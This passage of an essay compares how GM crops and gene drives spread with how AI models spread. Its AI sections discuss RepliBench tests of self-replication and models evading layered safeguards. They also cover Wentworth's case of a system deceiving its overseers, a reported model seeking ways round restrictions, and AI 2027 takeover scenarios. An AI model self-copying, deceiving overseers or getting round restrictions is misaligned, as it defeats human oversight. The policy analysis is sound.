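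A real trial might stay contained. If it escapes containment with probability q and otherwise reveals everything, it is worth 0.675(1 − q) at a 25 per cent risk, so a one-in-ten chance of escape reduces its value by only a tenth. The loss seems small because the damage is only four times the benefit. If the damage were 40 times the benefit, the trial would be worth running only if q were below about 4 per cent.

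### Organisms designed to die out

Biologists have tried to make small trials possible again by building organisms that can't keep reproducing. The British company Oxitec has the longest field record with insects. The first mosquitoes it released widely were male *Aedes aegypti*, a species that spreads dengue. They carried a gene that kills their offspring unless the larvae get the antibiotic tetracycline. In the laboratory, 3 to 4 per cent of the offspring survived without it.

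From 2013 to 2015, Oxitec released about 450,000 of these males a week in the Brazilian city of Jacobina. *Transgenic Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes Transfer Genes into a Natural Population* (Evans et al., 2019) reported that between 10 and 60 per cent of the mosquitoes sampled, depending on the sample and the criterion, carried some DNA from the released strain. It suggested that interbreeding had probably made the local mosquitoes more robust. Oxitec objected, and in 2020 the journal published an expression of concern, noting that the paper had no data showing that the mosquitoes were more robust and that its title could mislead readers into thinking the transgene had spread. The DNA was not transgenic and came from the strain's Cuban and Mexican ancestors.

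The finding about ancestry still matters because it shows that Oxitec's design contained the transgene fairly well but not the rest of the genome. A surviving daughter passes the lethal gene to only half her offspring. The others do not inherit it but keep other genes from the released strain, which natural selection is not especially likely to remove. A test for the transgene alone would have missed those genes.

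The gene in Oxitec's later strain kills only daughters. Sons survive and pass it on, so once releases stop, the number of carriers roughly halves each generation and falls to about a thousandth after ten. The gene lasts longer than in the first strain but still disappears on its own.

Seed companies had a similar idea for crops. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and the cotton company Delta and Pine Land patented a way to make a crop's seeds sterile. It would have limited the spread of transgenes, but critics called it Terminator because it would also have stopped farmers from saving seed. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell it, and in 2000 governments advised against approving even field trials, so nobody has shown how well it works on farms. The method would have protected wild plants, but pollen from the crop could also have made some of a neighbour's saved seed sterile.

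For microbes, researchers have made survival depend on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature. *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids* (Rovner et al., 2015) describes *E. coli* bacteria altered so that some of their essential proteins work only with an artificial amino acid. When the researchers grew about 100 billion cells without it, they detected none that had escaped the dependence. The rule of three applies here too, so the escape rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 billion. A thousand-litre tank of dense culture holds about a million billion bacteria, and at that rate up to 30,000 of them could survive without the amino acid.

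### Drives designed to stop

Researchers have also designed drives that stop spreading on their own. In a daisy drive, the components sit in separate places in the genome, and each helps to copy the next. Nothing copies the first component, so half the offspring don't inherit it. In those offspring the second component is no longer copied, so it starts to disappear too, and so on down the chain. According to models, a few released animals could change a fairly large local population before the drive stops. But Esvelt and Gemmell want rigorous laboratory tests before anyone tries even a local drive outdoors, because people have never engineered something that they expect to evolve outside their control.

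A second approach is to use a drive that spreads only if carriers exceed a threshold share of the population. In *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) modelled drives that disrupt an essential gene and supply a working replacement, some of which have such a threshold. If the threshold were 30 per cent, the drive would die out after a few carriers strayed into the next valley. Even if every animal carried the drive, staff could reverse its spread by releasing a little over seven ordinary animals for every three carriers. Such a drive would suit staged testing far better than one that ten animals can start, provided its threshold holds outdoors.

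Others have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite a harmful one. The second drive leaves its own synthetic genes in the wild population, as *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out, so this isn't a true recall.

### Plans for the first field trials

Nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, according to Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026). The group hopes to start field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common. It keeps its gene-drive mosquitoes in Europe and the United States, where an escaped African malaria mosquito would find no wild population of its own species.

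A second programme, Transmission Zero, led by Imperial College London and two Tanzanian institutes, plans to test the useful gene before adding the drive. *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes mosquitoes that produce two molecules originally found in honeybees and frogs. The molecules slow the malaria parasite and shorten the mosquito's life, so most mosquitoes die before they can pass the disease on. Because they die sooner, natural selection should remove the gene if researchers release it without a drive. The programme keeps the gene and the drive in separate strains and intends to combine them only if the gene proves safe and effective.

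Stage 1 trials, without the drive, could start in early 2027. Nation.Africa's *'Gene drive mosquitoes' set for 2029 release to fight malaria* reported plans for a first gene-drive trial by 2029 and population-wide trials by 2030. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) describes a mosquito strain, made and kept in containment in Tanzania, that strongly inhibited parasites taken from infected children. The strain passes on its changes at a higher than normal rate only when a second strain supplies the cutting enzyme. Noble and colleagues had recommended separating the drive's components this way in laboratories near wild populations.

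Separating the strains keeps the early steps reversible, and researchers can use those steps to test whether the gene blocks malaria outdoors. To learn how a full drive spreads or how fast resistance builds up, they will still have to rely on cage experiments and models, or release a full drive, which they may not be able to reverse.

Events in Burkina Faso show why it is useful to start with a reversible step. Target Malaria reported that regulators, an ethics committee and local communities had agreed to a small release there, and that its partners released modified male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan on August 11, 2025. *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that the roughly 16,000 males fathered almost only sons but carried no gene drive. A week later the authorities sealed the project's facilities.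 APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* quotes a ministry statement that all activities had stopped. The government was still able to end the trial at that stage. If the males had carried a self-sustaining drive, sealing the laboratory might have had no effect on the mosquitoes in the village.

Conservationists have also argued over self-replication. *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), a motion before the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) in October 2025, would have asked members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms "capable of replication and transmission in natural ecosystems" for the time being. It failed by one vote, according to GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against GM organisms.

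The mosquito scientist Fredros Okumu argues in Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* (2026) that African countries should test gene drives themselves and not dismiss them because of speculative rumours. His argument is convincing for trials in cages and for trials of strains without a drive. But a country that ran an open trial of a full drive would be deciding for its neighbours as well.

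### Taleb's ruin argument

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk and former trader, goes further and objects to GMOs in general because they spread. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), he and four colleagues distinguish local harm from ruin, which spreads through a whole system and can't be reversed. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits local harm. They class nuclear power as a local risk, at least on a small scale, because an accident has limited reach. But if people keep repeating an activity that carries even a small risk of ruin, ruin becomes almost certain. If each release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing global disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 releases is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

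Supporters of GM crops can cite the National Academies, which found no substantiated evidence that the crops pose greater risks to health than conventional crops. But the crops' safety record is weak evidence about rare global disasters. If each year counts as one trial, 30 years without a disaster rules out only a risk above about 10 per cent a year. Counting each field as a trial would give a much lower limit, but fields aren't independent trials of a danger that builds up across the whole system.

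A stronger objection is that the calculation assumes a constant risk per release. If the risk starts at one in a thousand and halves with each release, the total stays below 0.2 per cent however many releases follow. Regulators might reduce the risk somewhat by learning from near misses, though they can't learn from ruin itself.

The argument also applies to conventional crops, which spread too. Since the 1930s, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds. Taleb and colleagues answer that traditional farmers changed crops slowly and locally, so mistakes died out where they arose, while a company can introduce one engineered trait on several continents within a few years. But breeders can also sell a conventional variety widely, so this objection applies more to rapid, uniform planting than to genetic engineering.

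The main weakness is that Taleb and colleagues treat GMOs as a single class. NewLeaf potatoes didn't spread by themselves, and StarLink maize hardly survived without farmers. A self-sustaining gene drive fits their description much better, because each carrier can start the process again. Anyone applying the argument to gene drives would still have to explain how changing a mosquito could ruin more than the mosquito population. The argument is a good reason to ask about spread before average harm, but it doesn't justify a ban on every GMO.

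### How people copy and alter models

Published weights have no fixed rate of increase, unlike a gene drive that increases by 35 per cent each generation. Their spread depends on how many people want them, and a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it.

People also alter the models they download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and traced which had been made from which. Developers make descendants by training a model further, compressing it, adding a small module or merging it with another. Some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

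Most families are much shallower. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had any offspring of their own. The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, quickly at first and then more slowly, as populations do when they fill a habitat. Here, growth probably slows because people lose interest when a better model appears. The older files remain available, so people could start building on them again.

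Laufer and colleagues treated each model's labels and documentation as its genes. Models with the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, but people were changing the models in the same directions.

The changes in licences are the most relevant to safety. Among about 320,000 pairs of parent and offspring models, 15 per cent had different licences, and the changes were mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Gemma's licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms. When that licence changed, the new one most often had no such conditions. Some developers may have dropped the conditions through carelessness rather than defiance. A developer can't rely on its licence terms staying attached to its weights through several generations, just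 as it can't rely on refusals that someone can train away.

The study is limited as evidence about danger because it covers only relationships that people recorded on one website, and it compares labels rather than behaviour. It can't show how many descendants lost their safeguards or how many people ran them.

### Can a model copy itself?

A model that copied itself would be much more like an organism. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations it published in 2025. They cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running.

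According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. Models have improved considerably since these results, which are more than a year old, so the results are better evidence of a trend than of what models can do now.

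A chain of tasks is harder than any one of them. If a model has an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, it completes all four 13 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per stage, that rises to 66 per cent. The chance of completing the whole chain can therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly.

A low success rate doesn't guarantee containment. A self-copying system spreads if each copy produces, on average, more than one lasting successor before somebody shuts it down. At a 13 per cent chance of success per attempt, eight attempts per copy would be enough. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the success rate, and it depends on how quickly people notice the copying.

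RepliBench measures whether a model can copy itself, but a model with that ability may never try. AISI found limited evidence of models showing this ability outside controlled environments. A gene drive spreads through ordinary mating, without any intent on the mosquito's part. But if a model did start to copy itself, a trial with a few users would be no safer than a gene-drive trial with a few mosquitoes. Developers would have to test for the ability in a closed environment before starting such a trial.

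### Habitat, computers and money

| What spreads | What makes the next copy | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop transgene | Plants, through seed and pollen | Its cost to the plant, suitable habitat and nearby relatives |
| Self-sustaining gene drive | Carriers, through mating | Resistance, isolated populations and the range of the species |
| Published weights | People who download or alter them | Demand, computers and money |
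| A model that copied itself | The model | Computers, money and people who shut copies down |

An organism finds what it needs in its habitat. A mosquito larva, for example, can grow in a puddle. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which somebody has to pay for. This makes the strongest models easier to contain than bentgrass, because relatively few facilities can run them, and the companies that own those facilities have customer records and can switch machines off.

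Unlike most habitats, however, the supply of suitable computers is growing. Developers also keep making smaller models that can do what only large ones could before. A copied model would still need its hosts to overlook it or accept its payments, and RepliBench provides little evidence about how quickly a computing company would notice it.

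## Speed of spread, delay of harm and the next model

Even a technology that spreads very quickly does little damage if people notice a fault the day it appears and fix it the next. What matters is how fast use grows compared with how fast people respond. Suppose use doubles every T, and a time L passes between the start of a harm and an effective response. In that time, use grows by a factor of

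2^(L/T).

If use doubles every year and the response takes five years to work, use grows 32-fold in that time. If use doubles every month and the response takes six months, use grows 64-fold. The second response is ten times as fast, but use has grown more by the time it works.

The delay L includes the time it takes for the harm to become visible, for somebody to connect it with the technology, for somebody with authority to decide what to do, and for the remedy to take effect. For StarLink maize, the last step alone may have taken six years. Because only the ratio of L to T matters, halving the delay does as much good as halving the speed of spread. In the second example, either change reduces the growth from 64-fold to eightfold. A developer that can't find harms sooner can therefore get the same protection by releasing more slowly.

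### Thirty years of GM crops

GM crops spread about as fast as the technology in the first example. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the crops, counted 1.7 million hectares worldwide in 1996, when large-scale planting began, and 52.6 million in 2001, 31 times as much. American soybean farmers were among the quickest to switch, according to US Department of Agriculture figures.

| Year | World area of GM crops (million hectares) | GM share of US soybean area |
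|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.7 | 7% |
| 1997 | 11.0 | 17% |
| 1998 | 27.8 | 44% |
| 1999 | 39.9 | 56% |
| 2005 | 90.0 | 87% |
| 2019 | 190.4 | 94% |

The world area of genetically modified crops doubled about every eight months between 1996 and 1999, but only about every nine years over the next two decades. Growth slowed because most farmers who wanted the crops and were allowed to plant them already did. The formula therefore suits the early years best.

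When laboratory research raised alarm about monarch butterflies in 1999, GM crops already covered 23 times as much land as in 1996. The area grew by another third before field studies produced reassuring results in 2001. Most of the insect resistance to Bt crops appeared after 2005.

The farming calendar helped regulators somewhat, because even in the years when the crops spread fastest, researchers could examine the results after each harvest before farmers planted more.

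### How late an invasion can begin

Plants that spread by themselves can take much longer to cause trouble. The ecologist Ingo Kowarik (1995), in *Time lags in biological invasions*, traced 184 introduced tree and shrub species that had begun to spread in the German region of Brandenburg. They started spreading an average of 147 years after their introduction (170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs).

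Jeffrey Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, distinguished delays that are a normal part of population growth from delays that last longer than growth alone would explain. Even normal delays can be very long. A plant that covers one square metre and doubles its area every five years will cover only a tenth of a hectare after 50 years, and few people will have any reason to notice it. After 116 years, it will cover 1,000 hectares. The second kind of delay may end when the climate changes, a pollinator arrives or the plant adapts to its new home.

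Thirty years of commercial GM crops is a short record compared with Kowarik's average delay. But that average includes only species that did spread, so it shows how late an invasion can start, not how likely one is. Maize and soybeans hardly survive without farmers, with or without a transgene. Kowarik's figures are more relevant to the engineered American chestnut, which is meant to persist in forests.

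### From a million users to a billion

ChatGPT spread far faster than any crop. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and it had a million users after five days. By a widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million after about two months, so the number doubled roughly every eight days. At that rate, use would grow more than 100-fold during a two-month response.

Growth then slowed, as it had for crops. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). More than a billion people now use AI, so the number of users can double only about three more times before it includes everyone alive. Any further rapid growth will have to come mostly from people using AI for longer or trusting it with more.

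A company with hundreds of millions of users can also give all of them a new model within days, without any period of doubling. The number of users then hardly grows during the delay, so the formula gives a reassuring result even though the release started at full size. Multiplying the number of users by the length of the delay works better in such cases.

The flattering GPT-4o update was live for about five days in a service with 500 million weekly users, so it caused at most 2.5 billion person-days of exposure. A product that started with a million users and doubled that number every month would cause about 2.8 billion over six months. Even a quick reversal in a large service can therefore allow about as much exposure as a slow response to a small, fast-growing product.

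### Where logs help

Large numbers of users also help a developer to find faults quickly. If a hosted model handles a million sessions a day and a fault occurs in one session in 100,000, the fault will occur about ten times a day. A monitor that catches only one case in ten would still find one on most days. For visible faults that occur within a conversation, the developer therefore has an advantage over a seed company, because an ecologist studying a crop usually has to wait for the next growing season to get more data.

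Logs help much less with harms that build up outside the conversation. A child who started secondary school at 11 in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, will finish in 2029. If relying on chatbots for homework weakens the child's writing, the effect may not be clear until then, and each conversation may look harmless. An employer's decision to stop hiring junior staff may never appear in a chat log. Economists can look for the effect in employment statistics, but they have to separate it from the effects of interest rates and trade. Emotional attachment is also hard to detect, because a lonely person who comes back every evening may look like a satisfied customer in usage data.

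For these harms, the delay can last years, as it does with crops. Researchers can shorten it by running trials in schools or following the same users over time, but they would have to start before the technology becomes so common that they can't find a comparison group.

### The argument that adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI's transformative effects would take decades. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be large but slow, because an invention has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Better models speed up only part of this process. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted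 with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in a later guide that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. A survey found that 12 per cent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat ChatGPT's use in its first two months as evidence of how fast AI diffuses, because curious people will try anything that gets enough attention.

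If they are right, serious use doubles over years, not weeks. If it doubled every two years, it would grow less than sixfold during a five-year delay before a response. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still held this November that human and organisational change sets the pace. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, similarly called AI "a rounding error in everyday life".

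This is a good argument about harms that require institutions to change, such as widespread job losses, but it is less reassuring about harms that a minority of users can cause or suffer. One per cent of 500 million people is five million, and criminals can use a model before institutions adapt to it. Developers can also remove some barriers to adoption themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the use of reasoning models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began selecting them automatically, so millions of people changed how they used AI without deciding to.

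Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that risks arise when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed. In the incidents of 2026, however, models acted on outside websites during their developers' own tests, which counts against this claim, at least if "deployed" means released to customers. But they are right that social effects are difficult to predict. They point out that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had expected did not happen. They recommend resilience, which means preparing institutions to cope with harms that nobody foresaw. That would reduce the damage done during the delay even if nobody noticed the harm any sooner.

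In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says he thinks the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### Learning about a model that is no longer in use

Slow harms pose a further problem for AI because researchers may not discover them until long after people have stopped using the model responsible. This problem hardly arises with crops. The EU approved the Bt maize MON 810 in 1998, and farmers still grow it. If researchers found tomorrow that its pollen harms a species of butterfly, the finding would apply to plants already in the fields.

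Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a developer would release nine successors to a model before anyone recognised a harm that took two years to show. Evaluators also struggle to keep up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a model typically takes at least one or two weeks, and in May 2026 it listed three recent models, from three different companies, that METR had not yet measured.

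METR tracks progress with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

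With the time horizon in place of the number of users, the same growth formula gives how much longer the best models' time horizon will be by the time somebody applies a lesson from an earlier model.

| Delay before people can use the lesson | Growth in time horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
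| 2 years | 11-fold | 100-fold |

These figures help to assess Robert Trager's objection that OpenAI's successive systems may differ too much for iterative deployment to work well. More frequent releases make the steps between models smaller. If a developer releases a model every two and a half months, the time horizon grows about 1.6-fold between releases, compared with tenfold if it releases one a year. This favours OpenAI's approach for faults that show up within weeks. But more frequent releases don't make a slow harm appear sooner. If a harm takes two years to show, the lesson has to apply to models with a time horizon 100 times as long, whether the developer has released two models in that time or ten.

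A time horizon is only a rough guide to how different two models are. The tasks mostly involve software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The estimates are also noisy. Cotra gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours.

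*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projected task length was 33 times what OpenAI had found and 41 times what Google had found. Naam also argues that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Models may therefore be changing less in practice than the table suggests. But a model that is only slightly more capable could still behave in a new way, because the time horizon measures only whether models succeed at tasks.

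Progress may also be speeding up. METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's view that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If the damage a model can do grows with its capability, faster progress strengthens Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slower adoption.

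Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. That reason is understandable, but developers that treat such evidence as a trade secret can't learn much from one another.

### Which lessons carry over

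Lessons about people probably last longest, because spammers and lonely teenagers behave in much the same way whichever model they use. What OpenAI learned from GPT-3 about adverts for dubious medicines is still useful, for example. Lessons about how models behave go out of date sooner. OpenAI found that its long-running model kept looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models.

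If progress is continuous, as OpenAI claims, the second kind of lesson should also carry over fairly well. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that progress is continuous, and lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible jumps. The list partly supports OpenAI's case, because the company got through all five without a catastrophe. But Mowshowitz is mainly worried about later jumps, which might defeat several safeguards at once.

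OpenAI relies on layers of protection, all of which would have to fail before a serious incident could occur. Suppose safety training and four further layers each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all five fail together one time in 100,000. Mowshowitz argues that a model able to get past one layer could probably get past the others, so the four further layers together add about as much protection as one. All five would then fail together one time in 100. Experience with weaker models may not reveal the difference, because the next layer will usually stop a model that gets past one by luck.

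Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, accepts that trial and error works in most technical fields. But people can fix only the problems they can see, so he thinks anyone worried about human extinction should concentrate on cases where trial and error fails. One case is a sudden jump in capability, after which the first system has to work on the first try. Another is a system that behaves well to deceive its overseers.

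Trying to fix problems can also hide them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks training a model on human approval has the same effect, because it rewards mistakes that people overlook as well as good answers. The flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' ratings, fits his account well. But the public noticed the fault within days, so approval training doesn't hide every problem for long.

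Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned people. He writes that a test would have had to "run for decades, at large scale" to reveal the problem. That is probably true of the full extent of the harm, but people already knew that lead was poisonous, and American public health experts warned in the 1920s against adding it to petrol. A long delay in responding can therefore also happen because people ignore a warning.

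People can also learn from safer systems first, even if they get only one chance with a dangerous one. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, considers an AI system that accepts correction in situations like those it was trained on, and asks whether careful iteration could make it accept correction in every situation. Its author takes the possibility seriously but thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

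OpenAI addressed these problems in its 2025 statement on safety, though it did not mention Wentworth. It said it would start work on dangers before they appeared in use, test models in secure environments, and look for safety methods that improve as models do, such as the AI-written criticism it had already used to help people notice flaws in a model's answers. It admitted that nobody has yet proved that greater intelligence can be used to keep a superintelligent system safe. If a future model were too risky, the company might give it only to trusted users, or release tools the model had made but not the model itself. Almost none of this depends on public release, so OpenAI would have to learn mainly in the laboratory about the dangers that worry Wentworth most.

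## What waiting costs and who decides

While researchers study a technology in the laboratory, people who could have benefited from it go without. Some writers on AI policy see this as the main lesson of GMOs and think governments were too cautious.

Andrew Grotto's essay *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* describes GMOs in terms that also fit AI. The long-awaited technology reached the market after a generation of research, with the promise of longer lives and less poverty. Most scientists and policymakers think its products are safe, but some commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe, and it has long been a villain in science fiction. The parallel suggests that expert confidence won't be enough to win public acceptance of AI, since it wasn't enough for GM crops in Europe.

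*Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, blames Europe's precautionary rules for the collapse of its agricultural biotechnology. It says the rules guarded against special hazards that nobody ever identified, and that academic laboratories abandoned the field while companies moved most of their work to the Americas. If so, the option-value models understate the harm from waiting. In these models, a planner who waits can still approve the technology later, but a country whose plant breeders have left has partly lost that choice.

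### Europe's halt on approvals

Europe's halt on approving GM crops lasted from 1998 to 2004. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes it as a political decision by member states to approve no more crops until they had agreed on stricter rules. One result was the 2001 directive that contains the step-by-step principle.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU denied that any moratorium existed, but the WTO panel found a de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, when the panel began (WTO, 2006). The panel also found undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in the complaint, and ruled against individual countries' bans on GM products because no adequate risk assessment supported them.

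But the panel rejected the claim that the moratorium itself broke the rules on risk assessment. According to the Oakland Institute, a campaigning research group, the panel also never considered whether the EU could require approval before sale, because the complainants hadn't raised the question. The EU lost over the moratorium because it had failed to reach decisions, and the panel might have accepted a prompt, well-supported refusal. A government that wanted to pause AI releases could avoid the same mistake by stating what it wanted to find out and when it would decide.

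American industry groups estimated that the halt cost US exporters about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS, an EU research news service. That figure overstates the loss to the world as a whole, since farmers elsewhere could sell to Europe instead. Economists estimated that the EU itself gave up benefits of about €309 million a year from three crops, or less than €1 per person. Europeans could wait because they had plenty of ordinary sugar and maize.

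### The dispute over Golden Rice

The strongest case against delay concerns people who had far fewer alternatives. Vitamin A deficiency from poor diets blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Rice plants make beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in their grain. In 1999 researchers produced a prototype of Golden Rice, which has two added genes that restart production in the grain.

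Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, applied option value to India's failure to approve the rice. Taking its health benefits as known, they calculated that postponement made sense only if the government saw the costs of approval as at least $199 million a year for about a decade. These perceived costs could include political trouble as well as any danger from the crop. Wesseler and Zilberman also estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life because of the delay.

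Wesseler and Zilberman therefore treat the $199 million as a measure of the opposition's power, not as an estimate of harm from the rice. The number of lost years became better known. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used it to support the claim in its title.

Critics objected that Wesseler and Zilberman started counting in 2002, when no farmer could have planted Golden Rice. The Ecologist's *Golden rice* reports that the seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines only in 2001, and that confined field trials were under way there by 2008. More than 14 years after the work began, the best varieties still yielded less than otherwise identical rice. WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* describes the same problem, based on research by Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic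 Glover.

The estimated loss depends heavily on the starting date. Wesseler and Zilberman assume that farmers adopt the rice along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first. If breeders had needed until 2010 to get the rice ready, regardless of what regulators did, more than four-fifths of the estimated loss between 2002 and 2012 would disappear.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Regulators approve one insertion of the genes, called an event, and breeders then cross it into each local variety. Without the cost of approving each event separately, breeders could have worked on many in parallel. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show how much sooner breeders would have solved the yield problem.

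Critics also pointed out that the deficiency had other remedies and that the Philippines had reduced it without Golden Rice. Wesseler and Zilberman agreed that affordable alternatives would make the rice unnecessary, but said they had chosen India because they expected the problem to last longer there. One of their assumptions lowers the estimated cost of delay. Wesseler told Resource (2015) that the model values a year of life in India at $500, based on labour productivity and not on his own ethical view.

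The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, but a court halted it in 2024. In comments quoted by GMWatch, Stone said that the rice was still not ready and that nobody had proved it would remedy vitamin A deficiency. The study makes a convincing case that delay can lead to deaths, but its estimate of how many is much less convincing.

How much people lose when an AI model is delayed also depends on what they can use instead. When Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026, its customers still had the older ones. People would lose more from a delay if the new model could do something valuable that no earlier one could, such as find a treatment for a disease.

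### The EU's new law on gene editing

On June 17, 2026, Europe adopted a law that relaxes its rules for some crops made with new genomic techniques, which include the gene-editing tool CRISPR. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the law divides these plants into two categories. NGT-1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, they will treat the plants like conventional ones. NGT-2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which will still need a risk assessment and authorisation as GMOs.

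Plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't qualify as NGT-1, according to the Parliament's statement as reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. This fits experience with releasing GM crops. The Farm-Scale Evaluations had raised concerns about weedkiller tolerance, and the evolution of Bt resistance had raised concerns about insecticide production.

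In EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), critics said that the Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, find the reform limited because it offers no route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. The new rules will not apply until about mid-2028, three decades after Europe stopped approving GM crops.

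### When only the public has to wait

Withholding an AI model from the public doesn't stop development. A GM crop earns its developer nothing while it stays in the greenhouse, but an AI company can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, including for the next model.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its case against delay on this difference. Its mid-2026 note *Beware delaying public deployment* is mainly about two dangers, that an AI system with goals nobody intended takes control, or that a small group uses one to seize power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

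1. A company's staff use a model to automate AI research before the public can use it.
2. That model helps build a more capable successor, and its goals shape the successor's goals.
3. By the time the company considers releasing a successor that could take control, intervening will probably be too late. The successor may seem safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it.

A long delay before release leaves the public and most of the government with little idea of what the best models can do. It also keeps those models from outside safety researchers and concentrates power in the companies that have them. The note recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and use by its own staff. If a model is nearly able to automate AI research, the note would even prefer that the company release it publicly before using it for that work.

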